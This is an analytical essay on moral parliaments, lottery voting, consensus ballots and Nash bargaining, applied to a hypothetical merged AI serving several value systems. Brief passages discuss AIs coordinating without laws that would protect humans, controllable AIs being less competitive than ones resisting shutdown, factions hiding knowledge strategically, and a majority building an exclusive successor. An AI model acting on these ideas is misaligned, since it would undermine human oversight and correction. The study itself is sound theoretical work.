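# Moral parliaments and internal bargaining in AI agents that combine several value systems

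## What is a moral parliament, and how could it describe a merged AI?

A moral parliament is a model of how a person could decide what to do while unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines an assembly whose delegates represent the competing theories, works out what they would decide after bargaining and voting, and acts on the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord.

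The same model may describe a merged agent, a single AI that serves the goals of several earlier AIs. Such an agent inherits several value systems, meaning sets of goals or moral theories that rank outcomes, and these will conflict on some decisions. We can picture each value system as a faction with its own delegates. How well that picture fits depends on where the analogy between the agent and a person holds, so we consider the person first.

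### Alice's parliament

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is morally permissible. Her uncertainty is moral, so more facts about malaria would not remove it. A person's credence in a theory is the probability she assigns to its being true. MacAskill and colleagues argue that on very many moral questions, people ought to have some real credence in views they do not favour. One reason they give is that people are often overconfident. In research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

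*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a short blog post, describes the moral parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, so a theory with 40% credence gets 40 of 100 seats. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as in proportional chances voting, but the person actually takes the option with the most votes.

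Bostrom gives the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total happiness. That person lives mostly selfishly but gives some income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates win the issue that matters most to them by giving way on others.

An example with invented numbers shows why delegates would make deals. Suppose Alice has a second £20 next week to spend on a takeaway or more nets. She has 60% credence in a lenient theory, on which her own enjoyment counts for most, and 40% in a demanding theory, on which the children count for most. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each possible utility multiplied by its probability. The table shows the utilities for the four ways of spending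 the money. Its last two columns are for a rival to the parliament, discussed below.

| This week, next week | Lenient theory (60%) | Demanding theory (40%) | Credence-weighted total | Total with the demanding theory's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, takeaway | 12 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Dinner, nets | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Nets, takeaway | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Nets, nets | 0 | 16 | 6.4 | 12.8 |

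If a lottery weighted 60 to 40 settled each week separately, the lenient delegates could expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and the demanding delegates 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. If they agree instead on dinner this week and nets next week, they get 10 and 8 respectively. This change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is available, as is the case for dinner followed by nets. The lenient delegates have a reason to bargain only because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome. Without that belief, the 60 of them could outvote the other 40 both times and get 12.

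Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and admitted that it left much undetermined. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, therefore treat it as a family of possible methods that differ in their voting rules and in how motions come before the parliament.

### Two rival rules

A simpler rule is to follow one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence, and ignore the rest. Under this rule, Alice buys both meals. The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, which MacAskill and colleagues illustrate with a doctor, Susan, who is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. She can divide a medicine between a human patient and a chimpanzee, which is slightly wrong on either view, while each of her other two options is extremely wrong on one of them. Dividing the medicine is a compromise option that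 ranks highly on both views but first on neither, so a person who follows a favourite theory will never choose it.

The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so the rule follows egoism. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in 2014, gave it up in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that the rule can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

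The more popular rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given theory. One multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default, arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about the weather or a diagnosis. In Alice's case, the rule picks dinner and then nets, with a total of 9.2.

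That answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because a theory's utilities have no natural unit. Doubling every number in the demanding theory's column doesn't change how it ranks options or lotteries, yet nets in both weeks now wins by 12.8 to 12.4. (The delegates would still make their deal, because the demanding side now compares 16 with 12.8 instead of 8 with 6.4, which leaves its preference unchanged.) So the rule needs a way to compare the strength of reasons across theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count will agree on the value of saving a human life, and that fixes a common unit. It is much harder to find a shared value like this between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

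Critics also object that the rule is fanatical, meaning that a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes can dominate a decision. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If the absolute ban is represented as a value of minus infinity, the rule forbids the lie, and would do so at any credence above zero. MacAskill and colleagues answer that tiny probabilities of infinite outcomes also cause trouble for ordinary decision theory, so a solution to one problem should solve the other. They concede that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution. In a parliament of 100, the theory that bans lying would hold one seat, however high the stakes it assigns to lying.

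### Trading or merging

The proposal to merge AIs came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, in a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). Dai started with two companies that want to cooperate by either trading or merging. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a company pursue goals other than its owners'.

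Two AIs facing the same choice have a better option. They can create a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no goals except the agreed ones, so there are no ongoing agency costs. Each original AI only needs to check, during construction, that the new one will maximise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running.

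Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one agent. AIs that could not merge but could rewrite themselves might each adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. This process might stall when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party. The argument seems to assume that an AI's goals consist of something to maximise. Dai answered that an AI may have other goals, such as answering philosophical questions, but that once it has met those, its work on the remaining goals can be described as maximising something.

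In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them too. He also wrote that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it apparently could not merge with one that does not, which would make the controllable AI less competitive.

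Within two months of proposing the original plan, Dai had already found a difficulty with it, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Two AIs that are each rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory may refuse to merge into a third that is rational in the same sense, yet agree to merge into one that is not. A weighted average is therefore only one candidate design for the merged agent, and a parliament is another.

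### From a person to a merged agent

If two AIs replace Alice's two theories, the arithmetic of her two weeks stays the same, and the same package is still better for both sides than the same lottery. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) compare moral uncertainty to group choice because the parts of the agent conflict but only the whole agent can act. That description fits a merged agent at least as well as it fits a person.

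Merging AIs also face the problem of units, because an AI's utility function has no natural unit. A weight of 40% means nothing until the parties agree on a scale as well. Their problem is easier than Alice's, because they only need a scale they can all accept, while she has to worry about whether hers is the right one. If an AI reported huge utilities to dominate the total, its partners would presumably insist on shrinking its numbers or its weight.

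The weights, however, mean different things in Alice's parliament and in a merged AI. A weight is a faction's share of influence, and in Alice's parliament the weights are her credences, which respond to argument. If she reads a convincing case that distance makes no difference to duty, the demanding theory gains seats. The lenient delegates have no grounds for complaint, since their seats only measured how likely she thought their theory was to be true. Suppose instead that an AI with the goal of protecting forests and an AI with the goal of supplying cheap electricity merge with weights of 60% and 40%. Neither faction is mistaken to have its goal, and no discovery in ethics could show that the correct split was 70 to 30. The weights record an agreement, which probably reflects what each AI owned and what it could have achieved alone. Changing them later would mean renegotiating the agreement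 or breaking it.

One objection to moral parliaments might succeed in Alice's case but does not apply to a merged agent, because the agent's weights were never an estimate of which moral principles are true. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whether or not she believes them, and not on her moral credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many who work on moral uncertainty find this implausible, since people cannot easily find out which principles are true and must decide somehow.

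If two separate AIs fail to agree on a merger, each carries on with its own resources, so their bargaining also has a real fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining of moral theories "only metaphorical" and see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the theorist has to choose a fallback. The AIs' fallback becomes much less clear once they have handed over their resources.

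Alice's parliament also has no history. Newberry and Ord take the options and credences as given, and have the parliament come into existence already in session whenever a decision arises. But a merged agent may act for years, and a faction that gave way in the first year may expect concessions in return in the third.

Alice's delegates exist only in her imagination and have whatever beliefs the theorist gives them, so they can keep believing in a lottery that never takes place. The factions of a merged agent might also be imaginary, a way of describing a single calculation. But they might instead be working parts of the system that model the agent and make plans. A part like that would soon stop believing in the lottery if it saw the most popular option win every time.

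Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament whose members are real in this sense. It consists of separate AIs that differ in architecture, training or prompts, and it can act only when a large share of them agree. Its purpose is safety, not merger. An argument that leads one member to a catastrophic conclusion should fail to persuade a sufficiently different member, so the parliament does nothing. In their illustration, three copies of the language model GPT-4 take on the outlooks of a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to stop it. Dale and Saad are unsure whether to let the members debate and make deals before voting. Deliberation might make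 the decisions easier for human overseers to follow, but it could also encourage groupthink and collusion and let particular members gain undue influence. Bostrom's version doesn't carry these risks, because its delegates are imagined, and they exist mainly to bargain.

There are two ways to build an agent that serves several value systems. In the first, the original agents fix the weights and the scale once, write the total into the new agent and disappear. The result is a weighted-sum maximiser, an agent that maximises one fixed weighted total of the original utility functions. When protecting forests conflicts with providing cheap electricity, it picks the option with the highest total. No part of it can renegotiate the terms, so the original agents' only protection is the care they took when building it.

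Alternatively, the merged agent can keep its factions, as modules or as whole AI systems, and let them reach a settlement, an agreement about how the agent will act in one or more decisions. It is uncertain whether such factions would stay distinct for long after a merger. While they do, they can renegotiate, which lets them fix a bad settlement but also lets a faction reopen a good one if it expects to do better next time.

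## How do delegates decide under proportional chances voting?

Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting for moral parliaments, though they point out that every voting method has at least one serious theoretical defect. Before voting, delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to vote together for a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion, and a lottery weighted by vote share picks the winner, so an option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance of winning.

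### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the rule with the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her credence among four moral views, represented by a total of 100 delegates.

| View | Delegates | What it cares about | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | The welfare of humans only | Pork pie |
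| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | The welfare of humans and animals such as pigs, but not clams | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | The welfare of all animals, including clams | Lentil curry |
| No Pork | 20 | An absolute ban on eating pork | Linguine or lentil curry |

If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dinner most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which views with a combined credence of 50% allow. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, which few delegates put first but none strongly objects to. The 60 delegates outside Human Welfare firmly oppose the pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare firmly oppose the linguine. Each vote for a dish adds one percentage point to its chances, so its opponents have a reason to bargain with the delegates who would otherwise vote for it.

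This seems too hasty about the 40 Human Welfare delegates. They rank the curry last because Kira would enjoy it least. They would prefer any lottery that gives the pie or the linguine some chance over curry for certain, so no deal about this dinner alone could win their votes. They might trade their votes for a few votes on another motion, since a single meal probably matters little to them, but then the verdict depends on the parliament having other motions to vote on. Without any deals, the curry gets at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork.

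### Why use a lottery?

Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a bloc with 51 of 100 votes gets its way on every motion. Under the lottery, the other 49 win 49% of the time. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) measure a group's power by the chance of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. Under plurality voting, that power jumps from zero to one as the group passes half of the votes, while under the lottery it rises in proportion to the group's size, which gives minorities the protection that Newberry and Ord want.

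They also argue that the lottery encourages compromise. Every vote has some chance of deciding the outcome, so even a large majority has a reason to find out what a small minority would accept.

We can test this on the merged agent described earlier, whose forest faction has 60% of the votes and whose electricity faction has 40%. Suppose the agent must decide about a new power line. It can cancel the line, which is worth 1 to the forest faction and 0 to the electricity faction. It can build the line straight through a forest, which is worth 0 to the forest faction and 1 to the electricity faction. Or it can take a longer route around the edge, which is worth 0.8 to each. If both factions vote for their favourites, the forest faction can expect 0.6 and the electricity faction 0.4. The long route gives them 0.8 each, so both have a reason to propose it.

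Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding such options than the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which tends to pick extremes. The example supports this. A weighted total of these utilities ranks the long route first only if the forest faction's numbers get between 20% and 80% of the weight, and that depends on the choice of scale. Both factions prefer the long route to the lottery whatever the scale. But the lottery limits which compromises they will accept. The forest faction wants more than 0.6, so it would reject an option worth 0.45 to each side, even though that option spares both of them their worst outcome.

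### A deal worth breaking

Suppose the factions agree on the long route and then vote in secret. The table shows what each can expect, with the forest faction's number first.

| | Electricity faction votes for the long route | Electricity faction votes for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Forest faction votes for the long route | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.48, 0.88 |
| Forest faction votes for its favourite | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.6, 0.4 |

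If the forest faction alone breaks the deal, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.8, for an expected value of 0.92. If the electricity faction alone breaks it, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. Each faction does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both vote that way they get 0.6 and 0.4, which is worse for both than keeping the deal.

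Single delegates, like blocs, have an incentive to abandon the compromise. A forest delegate who switches from the long route to cancellation replaces a 1% chance of an outcome worth 0.8 to her side with a 1% chance of one worth 1. That gains her side 0.002 and loses the other side 0.008, however the remaining 99 delegates vote. A better compromise reduces this incentive but never removes it. If the long route were worth 0.99 to both factions, the forest faction would still gain 0.006 by breaking the agreement.

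So the lottery gives the factions a good reason to make a deal but no reason to keep it. Newberry and Ord's procedure has no step for enforcing promises. The prospect of future votes might deter cheating, if a faction that cheats today expects to suffer for it later. Contributors to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum discussion, also worried about prisoner's dilemmas between delegates. One suggested that selling votes is the easiest kind of enforceable contract, since a delegate who has handed over a vote can't then cast it differently. In the power-line case, both factions could hand their ballots to a part of the agent that can only cast all of them for the long route.

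### Honest ballots and random dictators

A delegate's ballot matters only if the lottery picks it, and if it does, she wants it to name her favourite. This makes these deals fragile, but it also means that delegates vote honestly unless there are deals to make, since they otherwise gain nothing by voting for anything else.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied every rule that turns voters' rankings into a probability for each option, and showed that few of them are strategy-proof. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter, whatever her utilities, can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. One such rule draws a ballot at random and picks the option at the top of it. Another draws two options at random and lets a majority decide between them. Gibbard called both unattractive, but he proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random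 mixture of rules under which only one voter has any influence and rules that can only select from one fixed pair of options.

With at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that never select an option everyone ranks below some other are random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding alone. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer something else, only plain dictatorship remains, with the same voter deciding every time. Gibbard's proof relies on an option like the long route, which each side values above its own chance of winning. Everyone would therefore prefer getting that option for certain to the lottery, but a random dictatorship never selects it.

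The designers of a merged agent therefore can't give every faction some power, ensure that the long route wins whenever all factions prefer it, and also guarantee that no faction ever gains by voting insincerely. Newberry and Ord think the name "random dictator" misdescribes their rule, because their delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. In Gibbard's terms, though, a delegate who votes for the compromise misreports their favourite, and gains from doing so only if it changes how someone else votes.

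Gibbard's theorem covers ballots that rank the options. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) reports that Aanund Hylland proved a similar result in 1980 for rules that also consider how strongly voters prefer one option to another. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) shows, however, that a looser definition of strategy-proofness admits more appealing rules, including some that come arbitrarily close to ordinary voting without a lottery. *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (2026) treats voters' positions as points on a sphere. Truthful rules must still be random dictatorships if they have to be efficient when voters split into three camps. Compromise becomes possible in four or more dimensions if the rules only have to be efficient with two camps.

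### Rules that make consensus an equilibrium

Under the basic rule that Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose in *Some chance for consensus*, each voter fills in one ballot naming a consensus option and another naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the rule draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option on it wins.

Their opening example closely resembles the power line case. Six of ten voters want the status quo, four want a new motion, and all ten think an amended motion is almost as good as their favourite. If the fallback were a majority vote, the six would block the amendment and wait for the vote. With a lottery as the fallback, blocking the amendment gives a 40% chance of the motion they like least, so they agree to the amendment.

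The same change removes the incentive to break the deal over the power line. If even one forest delegate withholds a consensus vote, the electricity faction's ballots no longer count for the long route, and the lottery between favourites takes place. The forest faction then gets 0.6 instead of the 0.92 it could have got by cheating under the original rule. If the electricity faction breaks the deal, it gets 0.4 instead of 0.88. Both factions get 0.8 if they keep the deal, so they now prefer to keep it.

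Heitzig and Simmons consider any number of voters who can talk beforehand but cannot sign binding contracts. They prove that once the voters agree on an option that nobody thinks worse than the lottery, and that cannot be improved on for everyone at once, no group of them can gain by backing out, even if its members can bind one another. But a parliament can also get stuck with the lottery. If two or more voters withhold their consensus votes, no single voter can restore the agreement by changing her own ballot. The factions then have a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because nobody gains by cheating.

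A holdout is harder to deal with, because a third faction with one delegate in 100 could block the long route and send everyone back to the lottery. Full agreement may also be rare when there are few options. In Heitzig and Simmons's simulations with three options, 58% to 77% of voters preferred the most widely acceptable option to the lottery, depending on the assumptions. With 24 options, 78% to 100% did. Factions that can invent new options therefore have a better chance of finding one that suits everybody.

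Heitzig and colleagues deal with holdouts by making votes conditional. In their rule, called Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 13% of voters don't approve it. For each option, the approvers are the largest group of voters whose conditions all hold. Each voter controls an equal share of the winning probability, which goes to the option with the most approvers among those she approves.

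Suppose there are 60 forest delegates, 39 electricity delegates and one who hates the long route. The 99 can each give the long route a rating of 2, which counts as approval only if less than 2% of delegates do not approve. The holdout is just 1%, so the long route wins with a probability of 99% and the holdout's favourite gets the other 1%. If one more delegate defects, the share who do not approve reaches 2%, the other ratings stop counting as approval, and every ballot goes back to its delegate's favourite. Heitzig and colleagues prove, for a case with three factions, that full consensus can withstand any coalition, even if one faction has a majority, provided the factions value the compromise highly enough.

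The benefit of MaxParC looks modest in simulations of almost three million decisions. On a scale from a voter's worst option (0%) to her favourite (100%), MaxParC averaged 61%, compared with 57% for a plain lottery over ballots and 67% for plurality voting.

They also ran an experiment in which 616 people voted for small sums of money in groups of five. Simulated players filled empty places in about half of the rounds. After trying both MaxParC and plurality voting, 32% chose MaxParC. People whose interests usually matched the majority's were much more likely to choose plurality. An AI that brought most of the resources to a merger would presumably prefer plurality too, so its partner would have to make proportional power a condition of merging.

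Börgers and Smith analyse a rule almost identical to the consensus ballot, for voters who may not know one another's preferences. They show that, judged by what each voter believes when she votes, the rule can do at least as well as random dictatorship for every voter, and sometimes better. But no rule can guarantee this when judged with everyone's preferences known.

Suppose the forest faction accepts the long route because it thinks the electricity faction wants to build straight through the forest. It later learns that the electricity faction's favourite was to upgrade an old line, which is worth 0.9 to the forest faction. The lottery would have given the forest faction 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than the 0.8 it accepted with the long route. Had it known, it would have voted differently, and it now has a motive to reopen the deal.

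### Could factions believe in a lottery that never happens?

A real lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Bostrom's imaginary lottery, which Newberry and Ord adopt, avoids this and the other drawbacks of acting at random.

How well the device protects a minority depends on whether the minority can make a deal. If the forest and electricity factions can enforce their promises, all 100 ballots name the long route and the device works as intended. If they can't, the ballots split 60 to 40 and the forest faction gets everything, whereas a real lottery would have left the electricity faction with an expected 0.4. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one contributor noted that a small minority on a question with two answers would never win and would never know why. Another described a single decision in which one theory rates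 option A vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory rates A marginally better. A wins because the theories have nothing to trade.

The device is still coherent as a thought experiment. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually see through it, but reply that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not.

We can estimate how long a fake lottery would fool a faction that keeps track of results. Suppose the forest faction starts out 99% sure that the lottery is real and then wins ten votes in a row, each by 60 to 40. A real lottery would produce that run only 0.6% of the time, but plurality voting would produce it every time, so the faction should now be about 63% sure that the lottery is fake. Suppose it is then offered an enforceable deal worth 0.8. If it refuses, it gets 1 if plurality decides and 0.6 if a lottery does. Refusing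 is better whenever the faction thinks plurality is more likely than not, so it should now refuse.

Delegates can't learn which rule is in force from a unanimous vote, because an option with all the votes wins under either rule. A parliament that always reached full agreement could therefore stay deceived indefinitely, but each failure to agree would weaken the deception. The majority would benefit from discovering that it can win every vote. A minority that discovered this first would have a reason to keep quiet, because it would lose its bargaining power if the majority found out.

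A faction that could read the agent's code would find the counting rule there without having to watch any votes. Even without the code, a faction that makes plans has to predict what the agent will do, and belief in the lottery leads to bad predictions. An electricity faction that expected a 40% chance of the direct route might keep preparing for routes that the agent never built. To maintain the deception, the designers would have to hide information that the factions need for planning.

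Some contributors to the LessWrong discussion preferred to limit the delegates' abilities. One proposed delegates who forget that they have already voted on an issue. Another doubted that delegates should have real intelligence, and suggested a fixed algorithm to decide which deals each one accepts. An algorithm could act as if the lottery were real without holding any belief about it that it could discover to be false. This might suit a merged agent whose factions are only a way of describing a calculation, but it would not suit one whose factions are whole AI systems with their own plans.

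The consensus ballot gives the designers much of what Bostrom wanted without deceiving anyone. When the factions agree on a good enough compromise, there is no lottery, and Heitzig and Simmons's result holds even if all voters know one another's preferences and understand the rule. But the agent has to actually hold the lottery when the factions fail to agree. If the forest faction suspected that the agent would refuse to act on a minority's ballot, it would withhold its consensus votes and wait for the outcome worth 1.

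Some decisions may be too important to leave to a lottery. Heitzig and colleagues recommend their rules for frequent decisions that are not momentous. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reports that participants in two workshops considered an AI that combines several value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that leaves out the other value systems, and none of the voting rules the participants tried reliably prevented this. Under plurality voting, the forest faction could permanently exclude the electricity faction at the first opportunity. Under a plain lottery, it would have a 60% chance of doing so and a 40% chance of being excluded itself. A consensus ballot could secure a compromise successor that serves both factions, provided that each would rather share the successor than gamble on controlling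 it alone.

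## What would the factions agree to by bargaining instead of voting?

When delegates reach full agreement, the lottery matters only because it sets what each side could have expected if the talks had failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out voting and ask what competing moral theories would agree to by bargaining alone. They use bargaining theory, which predicts which agreement parties will reach when several would make all of them better off than having none.

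### The Nash bargaining solution

Each theory in the model is a player with its own utility function. The players choose from a set of options that includes lotteries, so they can agree on a 30% chance of one thing and a 70% chance of another. If they fail to agree, they get the outcome called the disagreement point. For the forest and electricity factions, the predicted settlement is the option that maximises

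(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the forest faction's expected utility from the option, d₁ is its utility at the disagreement point, and p₁ is its weight. For the electricity faction, these are u₂, d₂ and p₂. Each bracket is a faction's gain from agreeing, and the factions only consider options that leave neither with a loss. The weights add up to 1, and in the moral case they are credences. This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The original, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, treats all parties alike and has no exponents.

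Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that, taken together, only Nash's original solution satisfies. Rescaling a party's utilities must not change the outcome. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. Parties in identical positions must get identical utilities, which need not hold if the parties have unequal weights. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change what they choose. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, so it also favours even divisions. In the paper's example, one option gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6. The totals are equal, but the products are 16 and 12, so the solution selects the first option.

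A model of haggling also leads to the formula. If rational parties take turns making offers, their agreement converges on the Nash solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) proposes a way to train AI systems that mediate between several parties, and treats matching this solution as a core requirement for a trustworthy negotiating agent.

Nash's conditions describe good-faith bargaining, so they assume that the factions keep their promises or that some part of the agent enforces those promises.

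Splitting a faction in two doesn't change the outcome. If the forest faction became two identical factions with weights of 30% each, their terms would multiply to the original one, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. The solution therefore avoids the fault that Newberry and Ord found in following a favourite theory. An AI also couldn't get better terms by dividing itself before a merger, as long as its copies had to share its weight.

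### A long route worth 0.7

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories, three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to them, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The options match cancellation, the long route and the direct route in the power-line decision, except that the long route is worth 0.7 to each faction instead of 0.8.

If the forest faction's weight is p, the long route scores 0.7^p × 0.7^(1−p), which is 0.7 for any p. Cancellation and the direct route each score zero, because one side gains nothing. Only a lottery could score higher than the long route. Suppose the forest faction asks for a small chance, t, of cancellation, with the long route otherwise. Its utility rises by 0.3t, a fraction 0.3t/0.7 of what it had, while the electricity faction's falls by 0.7t, a fraction t. Since the weights are exponents, the change raises the product only if p × 0.3/0.7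 is more than 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.7. By the same reasoning, the electricity faction can gain a chance of the direct route only if p is below 0.3. At any weight in between, the factions agree on the long route without a lottery.

Outside that range, the solution shifts gradually. At p = 0.9 it is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of cancellation and a one-third chance of the long route, worth 0.9 to the forest faction and 0.23 to the electricity faction. A weighted-sum maximiser using the same numbers would also choose the long route when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, but it would switch to certain cancellation once p passed 0.7, leaving the electricity faction with nothing.

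Suppose the factions have equal weights and have agreed on the long route, then learn that the direct route was never possible. By Nash's fourth condition, the deal stands if the disagreement point hasn't moved. The forest faction might object that it gets only 70% of its best outcome, while its partner now gets the best it could hope for. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this kind of objection and mention a rival solution, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, that drops the fourth condition. It gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, so the forest faction would now get a 23% chance of cancellation, and the utilities would become 0.77 for the forest faction and 0.54 for its partner. Factions that bargain by this rule therefore have a reason to reopen a deal when they lose an option that neither was going to use.

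### What happens if the talks fail?

A party that has little to gain from an agreement is in a strong position, so the result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. Moral theories have no natural disagreement point, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three ways to choose it. The first is to use the worst available outcome for each theory. The second is a random dictator lottery, in which each theory's chance of being picked equals the credence in it. The third is to take the point from outside the model, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

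The table applies these to the power line with weights of 60% and 40%. The outside default appears twice because a merged agent could have one kind before the merger and another after it. The utilities for the AIs working alone are invented.

| If the talks fail | Fallback (forest, electricity) | What the factions agree to | Utilities (forest, electricity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each faction gets its worst outcome | 0, 0 | Long route | 0.7, 0.7 |
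| A 60–40 lottery picks one faction's favourite | 0.6, 0.4 | Long route, with a 12% chance of cancellation | 0.74, 0.61 |
| The two AIs never merge and work alone | 0.1, 0.6 | Long route, with a 14% chance of the direct route | 0.60, 0.74 |
| The merged agent does nothing | 1, 0 | Cancellation | 1, 0 |

The worst-case fallback makes the arithmetic simplest, but it could not happen, because no single outcome is worst for both factions. A merged agent could hold the lottery, but using it as the fallback counts the forest faction's 60% weight twice, once as an exponent and again as its chance of winning if the talks fail. As a result, the long route wins for certain only when that faction's weight is between about 44% and 56%.

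In the third row, where the AIs bargain before they merge, the electricity AI does better than its partner despite having the smaller weight, because it can get 0.6 without a deal. The parties should therefore be careful about what the weights represent. If they set the weights by what each AI owns, and ownership also determines what each could achieve alone, wealth counts twice.

Neither faction can leave after the merger, so bargaining needs another default for when they fail to agree. Doing nothing, which may seem the natural default, favors the forest faction because it wants the power line left unbuilt. That faction would gain nothing from any agreement and could veto every other option.

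A bad enough fallback can even give a tiny faction the outcome it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens with two options, and the invented numbers here meet their condition. Suppose the factions can only cancel the line or build the direct route, and the electricity faction's weight is 1%. If failing to agree would be worth −1,000 to the forest faction and −0.1 to the electricity faction, the solution is to build the direct route for certain. The forest faction loses despite its 99% weight because failing to agree would be so bad for it. AIs planning to merge would therefore have a reason to make failure as bad as possible for each other before the talks began.

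### Adding logarithms instead of utilities

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the option with the largest product also has the largest value of

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂)

This is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so only proportional changes matter. Raising a faction's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. The solution therefore favours compromises, because taking a little from a faction that is doing well to help one that is doing badly usually raises the sum. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so every faction gains something if there is an option that benefits them all.

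Because the score uses logarithms, the units of each faction's utilities also don't matter. Doubling one faction's utilities adds that faction's weight times log 2 to every option's score, so the order of the options stays the same. Doubling the demanding theory's numbers changed Alice's choice under expected choiceworthiness, but it doesn't change the Nash solution. With each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, dinner followed by nets has a Nash product of 10^0.6 × 8^0.4, or about 9.1. After the doubling, the product is about 12.1, which is still the highest.

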